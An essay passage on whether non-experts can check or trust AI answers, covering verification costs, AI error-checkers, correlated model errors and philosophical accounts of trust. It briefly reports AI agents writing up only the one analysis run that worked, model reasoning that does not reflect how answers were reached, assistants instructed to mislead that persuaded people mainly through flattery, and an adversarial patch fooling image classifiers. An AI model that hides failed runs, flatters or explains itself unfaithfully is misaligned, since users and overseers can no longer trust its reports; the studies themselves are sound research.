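David Bessis's engineers could test a plasma calculation by switching on their reactor. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, imagines a plant that nobody should want to test that way. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) supposes that an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion plant, using a method of controlling fusion that no human had thought of. The plant would produce cheap, clean electricity, and robots are ready to build it. Should people let them build it?

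A terawatt is the output of about a thousand large nuclear reactors, or roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Sahai would want to know how to contain a failure, whether the materials will behave as expected, what happens to the energy still in the system when the plant shuts down, and what else he should ask. If the plant held a minute's output when it shut down, it would have to get rid of 60 trillion joules, about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

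An AI system might offer a proof that the plant is safe, with a formal version that any proof assistant would accept. Sahai's answer is that "a theorem can only exist within a model". Suppose the proof concerns a wall that carries heat away from the plasma. If $q$ is the heat flowing through each square metre, $w$ the wall's thickness and $k$ the conductivity of the metal, one side is hotter than the other by

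$$\Delta T = \frac{qw}{k}.$$

If 10 million watts per square metre flow through a wall one centimetre thick with a conductivity of 100 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across the wall is 1,000 degrees. If the wall can withstand a difference of 1,500 degrees, the AI system can prove that the wall will survive as long as its conductivity is at least 100. But if neutrons from the reaction damage the metal and its conductivity falls to 50, the difference rises to 2,000 degrees and the wall fails. The theorem is still true, and checking the proof would not have revealed a mistake. To learn whether the metal will keep its conductivity, somebody has to expose samples to neutrons and measure them.

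Decades of experience with similar plants would help, but Sahai points out that the design is too new for that. To be 95% confident that a serious accident will happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, people would need about 30,000 plant-years without one, because a plant with exactly that accident rate would still have a 5% chance of running that long without an accident. So engineers would have to test parts, build small versions and reason from those to the full plant, and every step of that reasoning also relies on a model.

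Sahai doesn't ask people to repeat work that an AI system can do more reliably, including proving mathematical guarantees. He takes seriously the view that AI systems should also judge the model and the evidence, and even decide whether to build. He rejects it because enormous decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. His objection concerns who decides, so someone could accept it while believing that the AI system would decide well.

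Even if people were happy to leave the decision to AI, the tests would still take time. An AI system could plan them and read the instruments, but it could not learn the result of a ten-year test of a metal in less than ten years. It might find a way to age the metal faster, but then somebody would have to show that metal aged in a month behaves like metal aged in ten years. People who live near the site can't do any of this themselves, so they would depend on whoever ran the tests.

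### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists already report a milder version of this problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

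People who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 46% of them spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI produced, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

These are scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a laboratory is better off with too many good ideas than too few. But it makes choosing ideas, rather than producing them, the scarce skill. If a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and has 40 ideas, it tests half of them, and a poor choice does little harm. If AI gives it 400 ideas, it tests one in twenty, and most of what it gains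 from AI depends on picking the right ones. AI may learn to help with that choice, but its makers will need experimental results to tell whether it chooses well.

Robots could run more of the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual automated labs, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. He said that work with animals is much harder to automate and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

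Scientists also seem to check AI answers more when their requests need more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up by asking for clarification, checks or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. The messages can't show how often they checked answers elsewhere, such as in the lab. But if the requests that need the most expertise also need the most follow-up, a layperson who sent them would be least able to check the answers that most need checking.

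### Checking economics against its data

Economists have unusually good records to check, because many of their journals require authors to publish a replication package, which contains the data and code behind an article. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 packages from the five leading general journals. It repeated the calculations and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.)

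Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) reports a seemingly more reassuring result. More than 350 researchers rechecked economics papers themselves and fully reproduced over 85% of results, though they also found coding errors in about 25% of studies. These figures don't measure the same thing as the 3,460, which can include an article because of one mismatch in an appendix, even if its main conclusion is sound. The clearer difference is in labour, since three researchers with an AI workflow covered more articles than hundreds of people could reasonably have reopened by hand.

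Schwartz and colleagues also tested how the results of 1,908 articles changed when a little of the data was removed, a check that few referees have time for. In 963 of the articles, leaving out a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can easily change that much without anyone having made a mistake, so the change is a reason to look more closely at an article but doesn't show that the article is wrong.

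A perfect replication can still support a false conclusion. If a state raises its minimum wage during a boom and employment goes up, anyone can recompute the increase in employment from the records. Whether the higher wage contributed to that increase depends on what would have happened without it, which the records don't show.

### AI-written papers and published ones

Researchers have also checked papers that AI wrote from start to finish. Between January and April 2026, Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich had AI systems write 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, then checked them with an AI verifier. The verifier found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842, some of which invalidated the main result, according to an article in The Economist that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

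The Economist worked with Refine, a company that checks research. Refine picked 100 papers at random from those that the top five journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It checked them with several AI models, and a human reviewer looked over them for serious errors. The review found 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, so we can't conclude that AI's papers are eight times as likely to be badly mistaken. Different checkers applied different standards, and an error that one called "severe" might not have counted as "grave" for the other. The journals had also rejected most of what economists sent them, whereas nobody had weeded out the worst AI papers. A fairer test would mix AI drafts with human drafts and give them all to one checker who didn't know which were which.

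False alarms could matter even more. If a verifier checks for 50 kinds of severe error and wrongly reports each kind in 3% of papers, it would report at least one severe error in 78% of papers that had none, because $1 - 0.97^{50}$ is about 0.78. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower, but a count of papers with at least one error is very sensitive to it. Refine's human reviewer could have removed false alarms before anyone counted them.

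Other evidence does suggest that AI-written research has serious faults. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and that no paper met all the criteria scientists had set. Their work also showed that checking only the finished manuscript can miss problems. If an AI agent ran an analysis ten times and wrote up the one version that worked, the manuscript might look perfect, and a reader would need the logs to discover the failed runs.

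People can check records only if they can see them. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's enzyme discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. The records that might settle the matter belong to Anthropic, so even expert outsiders are in the position of laypeople.

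### When only judgement or time will tell

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether it will need a higher sea wall by 2060. People living there in 2060 will be able to check the answer without any training, but the town has to decide now. Waiting to see whether a prediction was right usually takes too long to be useful. Weather forecasts are an exception, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right, and after a year anybody can look at their record.

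Waiting will not help with a question such as why the Roman Republic fell. A reader can look up an AI system's quotations and dates, and may catch an invented one. But if the system argues that the ambitions of generals mattered more than the distribution of land, she would need to know the period well to judge whether it had weighed the evidence properly. If she doesn't, she can ask a historian, but premise 3 was supposed to make that unnecessary.

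Judgement is also needed in fields that look purely factual. In November, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The project had screened about 50,000 papers, mostly for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, but the 872 reported errors came from a detailed check of only 659. In *In defense of astrophysics*, the computer scientist Durrett (2026) relayed an assessment by his colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist who had looked at a few papers he knew.

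The first item on the list concerned a paper that said its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought this claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. He thought the proposed correction relied too heavily on one way of calibrating the measurements, which astronomers generally avoid using alone. Torrey did not choose his cases at random, so they don't show how many of the 872 are wrong. But he quickly noticed problems that most readers of the post would have missed.

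### When is a check worth buying?

Even where a good check exists, people won't always pay for it. A check is worth buying when

$$p \times d \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would detect the error, $L$ is the loss if nobody catches it, and $C$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose a builder has an AI system design a retaining wall. The design has a 2% chance of being wrong, and fixing a wrong design would cost $500,000. An engineer charges $5,000 to review it and would catch 80% of errors. Her review would save the builder $0.02 \times 0.8 \times 500{,}000 = 8{,}000$ dollars on average, which is more than her fee, so he should hire her.

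A year later, a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes. The review is now worth only $800, so he should save his money. The engineer is as good as before, but she has fewer mistakes to find. If this happens across many fields, people could stop paying for expert checks long before AI systems stop making errors.

The answer changes again if the design is for a dam above a town and a failure would cost $10 billion. Even at the lower error rate, the review is then worth $16 million. If the error rate fell by another factor of a thousand, the review would still be worth more than three times the engineer's fee. This is why Sahai's plant needs more scrutiny than an app does, however good the plant's designer is. Many people would pay more than the formula implies to avoid a small chance of mass death, because the formula uses an average, which obscures that risk.

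The formula assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the loss. If the builder will sell the house before the wall gives way and would bear only a tenth of the cost, a review worth $8,000 to everyone together is worth $800 to him. Laws that require an engineer's signature partly make up for this gap.

It also assumes that somebody knows $p$. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.002, engineers would have to check about 1,500 of its designs and find nothing wrong, even if they never missed an error. At $5,000 each, the checks would cost $7.5 million. No single builder would pay for them, though all builders rely on the error rate. If they all stopped buying checks because errors had become rare, they might not notice when an update to the model made errors common again.

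### Can AI check AI?

AI checkers make many of these checks much cheaper, and often better. In a study of clinical research papers, 15 language models caught between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors on average, while human reviewers caught about 27% (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that for economics papers with a single error, the share of errors that the best verifier detected rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months. The cheapest way to catch half of the errors became about 90 times cheaper in a year.

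A cheap AI check can make an expert's review no longer worth her fee, even if she is better at finding errors. Suppose the builder first spends $10 on an AI checker that catches 60% of the errors in his original design. The chance of an undetected error falls from 2% to about 0.8%, so the engineer's review is then worth only $3,200, less than her fee. This assumes that she would catch the same share of the remaining errors, and that the AI checker doesn't tend to miss the errors the designer missed. If it does, and catches only 10% of them, her review is still worth $7,200.

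Somebody therefore has to find out what the AI checkers miss. Both studies did this with errors that people already knew about. The clinical study had a fixed answer key, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a codebook of kinds of error and measured how well verifiers found them. Neither method can show how well AI checkers find a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that verifiers detected a smaller share of errors when a paper contained more than one, as bad papers usually do. The verifiers' confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding when a paper could go without human review.

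A high detection rate also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, since a checker that objected to every sentence would catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether their verifier's findings were valid, and Torrey did the same informally for the astrophysics list. Experts have to spend time on each false alarm, so a cheap AI checker can create work for the people it was supposed to replace.

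Experts may lose this advantage too. In an experiment with 288 researchers, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant were better at assessing whether studies were reproducible than teams that mostly left the work to it, but no better than teams without AI, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). Newer systems may do better. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI systems reproduce 48 social-science papers from the data and a description of the method. The AI caused about half the discrepancies, and the original papers caused the other half. With better models, the original papers caused a larger share. But Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that in economic theory, AI made it easier to examine a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace "the human judgment that locates the flaw". The Economist describes Kohler's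 and Toda's findings in the article that Cowen quotes.

In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) expects checking to become more expensive. He argues that as AI solves the easy problems, the remaining answers will be harder to check, and people will understand less of the subject around them. People could build machines to check the AI, but those machines would also be opaque and would need their own tools and maintenance. He concludes that expert judgement will become more valuable, though he doubts that experts will necessarily profit from this.

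So far he has been wrong about the resources that many computer checks require. His regress also doesn't apply to proof assistants, because people can understand how a small kernel works even if they can't follow the proofs it accepts. His argument is stronger for AI verifiers of economics papers, whose judgements are as hard to inspect as those of the systems they check. The regress can still stop there if somebody compares their verdicts with something more reliable, such as a planted error or the result of a new experiment. But a benchmark of planted errors becomes too easy as models improve, and replacing it takes people who know what a harder mistake would look like.

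## Can a non-expert tell when an AI's answer deserves belief?

Someone who can't check an AI system's answer has to assess the source instead, so premise 3 often depends on whether laypeople can judge how reliable the system is. Reliability alone isn't enough. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig, who argued that a good informant must be competent and also show some sign of it that other people can detect. If one station clock is right and another is an hour slow, a traveller who can't tell which is which may miss her train.

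Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that it need not be. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that she is willing to rely on, as often happens to jurors. She might use five kinds of evidence to choose between them:

1. The arguments that each expert gives
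2. Whether other experts agree
3. Appraisals by people who judge expertise, including degrees and licences
4. The experts' interests and biases
5. Their track records

People can look for the same evidence about an AI system. Track records could be better evidence for AI systems than for human experts, but agreement and good arguments are worse evidence.

### Arguments that a reader can't follow

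Most of what experts say in support of their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice usually can't tell whether it supports the conclusion either, but can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

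Suppose 80% of competent advisers can give a fluent, detailed explanation of their advice, but only 20% of incompetent ones can. A novice who starts at even odds and hears such an explanation should then be 80% confident that the adviser is competent. Now suppose an AI system explains itself fluently 99% of the time when its answer is right and 97% of the time when it is wrong. If she starts at even odds again, a fluent explanation should raise her confidence in the answer only to 50.5%. Even if the explanation is excellent, she would have to follow it to benefit from its quality.

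Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but this text may not faithfully describe how they reached the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites studies in which it did not, and adds that users often see only a summary of it, which a smaller model may have written.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

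| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their results are slightly more favourable to reasoning than that, since the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two (the figure for wrong answers is derived from other rates in the paper). But each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of a few points could be random variation, and no group did much better than guessing.

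Arguments for and against the answer were the only addition that clearly made people accept fewer wrong answers. An AI user can ask for both sides herself instead of relying on lawyers to supply them, as a juror must.

AI also weakens signs of expertise other than arguments. In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026), a software engineer writes that he can't appreciate Terence Tao's mathematics but knows what a Fields Medal is. Solutions to famous problems let outsiders recognise skill they could not judge directly. Once AI can solve such problems, neither outsiders nor the prize committees Bessis described can assume that a solution came with valuable new ideas. Goedecke is unsure whether AI systems lack new ideas.

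The same thing can happen to people who hire human experts. A well-argued report used to be decent evidence that a consultant knew her subject, but now she may have relied on a good AI model instead of her own knowledge. Clients could therefore find it harder to choose an expert even when they still need one.

### When several AI systems agree

A natural response to a doubtful answer is to ask another AI system. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two sources that are each right 90% of the time both say it is true. If their errors are independent, both will say so 81% of the time when the claim is true and 1% of the time when it is false. The probability that it is true is then

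$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 98.8\%.$$

If the second source copies the first, the probability stays at 90%. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is as reliable as he is. A second opinion adds weight only if the second source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. That can happen because the second source did its own experiment, or because it examined the first source's reasons and would have objected to bad ones.

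In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be evidence at least when they chose their guru carefully from many candidates, because a novice who knows nothing else about him then learns something from the size of his following. Their later agreement with him on a particular claim still adds nothing, because the evidence comes from how they chose him.

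AI systems from different companies don't usually copy each other's answers, but their developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such systems make the same mistake. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

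Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always erred together.

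Apply that correlation to the two sources that are each right 90% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

$$0.1^2 + 0.56 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.06,$$

instead of 0.01, and the chance that both are right rises from 0.81 to about 0.86. When they agree, the claim is $0.86/0.92$, or about 93%, likely to be true. The second opinion is worth having, but it adds about three percentage points instead of nearly nine.

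Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for weaker models, and the correlation among leading models hardly changed. Faulty tests are another possible cause. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Nobody has shown that such questions explain most of the shared errors.

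Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a layperson couldn't have known which one.

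Human experts also share errors, since they read the same textbooks, but probably fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, choosing a model from a different company did little to provide a more independent opinion. Evidence from outside the models may help more. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight AI answers all agreed. Telling a model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous verdicts tested. When the researchers supplied documents with evidence against the answer, 14–26.5% of wrong verdicts changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right ones. An answer that changes in response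 to contrary evidence therefore deserves more suspicion, although most of the wrong answers did not change.

### Exams and motives

A patient who sees a medical degree on the wall can infer that other doctors watched its owner work for years and thought her competent. The doctor also had to pass exams, and a person who can answer a few hundred questions about medicine has usually learned a lot that the examiners did not ask about, because that is the only practical way to prepare.

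An AI system can pass the same exams, but this is weaker evidence about what else it can do. The models in *Unanimously Wrong* gave unanimous answers to 59% of the questions in a standard set based on medical licensing exams, and 13.4% of those answers were wrong. On a set written to challenge experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of these models were small, and the best models available would probably do better. But a patient who had seen only the first result would have trusted the answers to harder questions far too much.

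Evidence about motives changes less when the expert is an AI. A mechanic may earn more if she finds a fault, and an AI company may earn more if users enjoy its answers and come back. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use such information without understanding the chemistry. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was much harder for a novice to detect, and a bias that several AI companies build into their models would be just as hard.

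In one respect, an AI user is better off than someone consulting a human expert. She can ask a system to value a house she says she is selling, then start a new conversation and say she is buying it. If the valuation changes, she knows that it depends partly on who is asking. She couldn't do this with a surveyor, who would recognise her the second time. The test won't expose a bias that affects both answers equally, but it is easy and takes no expertise.

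### Who keeps the track record?

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Judging a track record seems to require the knowledge she lacks, since she must know which past answers were right. Goldman replies that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner can't say which repair will work but can see afterwards whether the car runs.

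An AI system can build up a better record than any person. A surgeon may need years to perform 1,000 operations, while a model can answer 1,000 questions in an afternoon. All copies of a given version work the same way, so everyone who uses it can learn from one good test.

A model's record predicts its performance on new questions if those questions are similar to the old ones in ways that affect its accuracy. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right on average 92% of the time on one set of comparisons but only 71% on another, where the right answers may have been more debatable. A layperson may not know whether her question is similar enough to the old ones for the record to apply. She might think her question about a headache is routine when a neurologist would notice a detail that makes it unusual.

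Her own experience is even weaker evidence. A system that is wrong one time in eight still has about a 7% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. She also has to find out whether the answers were right, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

She therefore needs somebody else's record, which often comes from the company that sells the system. Independent researchers can be unreliable too. The same paper cites a review of studies claiming that AI performs better than clinicians, and the review found that only a tiny fraction of them were designed in a way that could support the claim. AI graders can also be unreliable. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those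 from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

Some AI developers accept that they owe the public better evidence. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) write that people should base their trust in AI as a source of knowledge on properties they can verify, starting with demonstrable competence. But testing competence requires someone to write the questions and know the answers, and in most fields only experts can do that.

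### How people respond to AI advice

Even people with good evidence about a source may not use that evidence well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and people can do both at once.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI system was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 28% of its correct advice and accepted about 61% of its incorrect advice. They were therefore right in at most 64% of trials and would have done better by accepting all the advice. Richer displays of the advice made people follow it more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

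Feedback does help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether the assistant could persuade the students on the fifth question.

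When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, not a reliable difference. They had learned almost nothing from several minutes of conversation about which kind of assistant they had. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

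Real AI systems are not usually instructed to mislead, so the experiments don't show how often people misjudge AI answers in daily life. They do show that people can use a track record if they can see it. They also give a reason not to rely on debate: assistants that argued for the truth had an advantage only when people were already confident of their own answer.

Many people get AI's help through a human expert, and two studies tested how they divide credit between the expert and the AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a student's courses with a simulated adviser, who for some of them overlooked an invalid course choice. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, in some groups because an AI assistant caught the error. Participants who saw an error rated the adviser less trustworthy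 and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they gave the AI assistant no extra credit for catching it.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 166 people who watched a technician scan a patient's leg for a blood clot. Errors again lowered ratings of the human expert, even though the final scan was always satisfactory. Participants also thought the technician was more expert when an AI system monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help or worked without it.

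People can reasonably think less of an expert after seeing a mistake. But a technician who asks for a check may be more careful than one who doesn't, and these participants gave no credit for that. They could judge only by what they saw, which rewards experts for hiding mistakes and favours chatbots, whose users may never find out which answers were wrong.

### Were people ever good at choosing experts?

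Defenders of the replacement argument can reply that laypeople were never very good at choosing human experts either. Goldman calls his own conclusions "decidedly mixed". He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of many mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't show that people prefer AI systems to experts.

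Another point in favour of the reply is that choosing well matters less as AI systems improve. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and people reject 28% of its correct answers and 39% of its incorrect ones, the rates found in the experiment on over-reliance and under-reliance. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject 266 correct ones and about 20 incorrect ones. Only about 7% of the rejected answers would be wrong, so someone with no better way of spotting errors should usually accept the answer. A layperson could do this without any skill at judging arguments.

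But she would have to know that the system was right 95% of the time on questions like hers. Patients have a similar problem with surgeons but seldom notice it. A patient who picks a licensed surgeon at random will usually get a competent one, because other surgeons train the candidates, fail some of them and can report those who later prove dangerous. Laypeople could rely on experts without being good at judging them because other experts had already done most of the vetting.

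AI systems need something similar, so the reply fails to defend premise 3 in fields where laypeople can't see for themselves how the answers turn out. But checking AI might take fewer experts, because every surgeon needs separate supervision, whereas a few hundred specialists could test a model for all its users, as long as they retest it when the company changes it.

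## Can an AI be trusted as an expert is, or only relied on?

A surgeon who operates while drunk wrongs his patient, and she can sue him or report him to his licensing body. If an AI system misreads her scan, she can't sue or report the system, even if specialists tested it carefully. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this difference matters for knowledge as well as for justice. She holds that science depends on trust between people who can be held responsible for their work, but that scientists now also depend on machines that can't be held responsible.

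### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen builds on what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of science have adopted since Hardwig. It concerns trust in a fairly demanding sense, the kind that someone can betray. Her argument has five steps:

1. Scientists who work together depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if there is somebody behind the work whom they have good reason to trust.
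3. It makes sense to trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. Scientists now depend in the same way on AI systems, which are not such agents.
5. Nobody else can take full responsibility for these systems, because nobody can fully understand how they reach their results.

If all five are right, the necessary trust view cannot account for science that depends on such systems. Koskinen finds the view convincing and AI useful. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory theory that fits both, but she doesn't tell scientists to stop using AI.

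The last step uses Paul Humphreys's distinction between opaque and essentially opaque processes. A microscope may be opaque to a biologist who never studied optics, but she could learn how it works, and its designers already know. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they could never know everything about it that matters to its results. Humphreys thought some computer simulations were essentially opaque by 2009. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers rather than the bridge, but even the engineers of an essentially opaque AI system can't fully explain how it works.

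The argument covers only some uses of AI. Koskinen agrees with Eamon Duede that scientists can safely take a hypothesis from an opaque system if they then test it by other means. A formal proof is also safe, because a proof assistant checks it regardless of its source. Her worry applies when the system's output is itself the evidence, as when an image classifier sorts a million photographs that nobody will check. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, adds that many machine-learning methods, such as decision trees, are transparent and often perform as well as opaque ones on neatly structured data. This eases the worry about some classifiers, but no existing decision tree can do what a large language model does.

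### Why reliance might not be enough

A scientist can rely on her colleagues to get things right, as she relies on a thermometer. Koskinen collects reasons why she needs to trust them too. They could invent data or steal the ideas she shares with them. They also make choices on her behalf that no measurement can settle, as the philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out. Suppose one of them screens chemicals for toxicity. If he sets a low threshold for raising an alarm, the team will reject some harmless chemicals, and if he sets a high one, it will approve some dangerous ones. He should set it according to how bad each mistake would be, so his colleagues have to trust his values as well as his competence. A classifier also trades one mistake off against the other, but it can't be held responsible for how it does so.

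Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists can justifiably depend on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They can compare its output with known cases, vary the inputs to see whether the results hold up, and check its past performance. Koskinen grants that this account describes what scientists do well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility altogether.

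*Of opaque oracles* answers her with the case of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. To depend on it, biologists need it to be reliable, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly. They don't need to trust the system itself or find someone who understands everything it learned. This is a good reply because it still places trust in people, but in those who tested the system rather than those who understand it.

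The examiners can test only for failures they think of. Koskinen describes how Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small patch that anyone can print. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness. People make strange mistakes too, but other people have had a long time to learn what those mistakes are like.

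Other philosophers reject the claim that only responsible agents can be trustworthy. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that a climber can trust her rope, in the sense that she stops questioning whether it will hold. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp call an AI system trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its function within ethical limits, as Mitja Kara summarises their view. Koskinen replies to accounts like Nguyen's that how the climber feels about the rope is a separate question from whether she is justified in relying on it. A broader definition of trust would make the third step of Koskinen's argument false, but there would still be no one to blame when the rope breaks.

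Perhaps the scientist and the AI system together form a single agent, and she is responsible for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a person's tools can become part of her as a knower if she is in a position to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that a scientist would notice if her classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler error. Andy Clark drops the requirement, since people don't monitor their own memories either. His point is fair for daily life, but historians don't accept recollections without question, and scientists have developed procedures to catch the errors that human minds typically make.

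### Answering for a machine that nobody understands

Peters thinks the last step of Koskinen's argument is wrong. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding how it works inside, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do the latter without fully understanding the system's inner workings.

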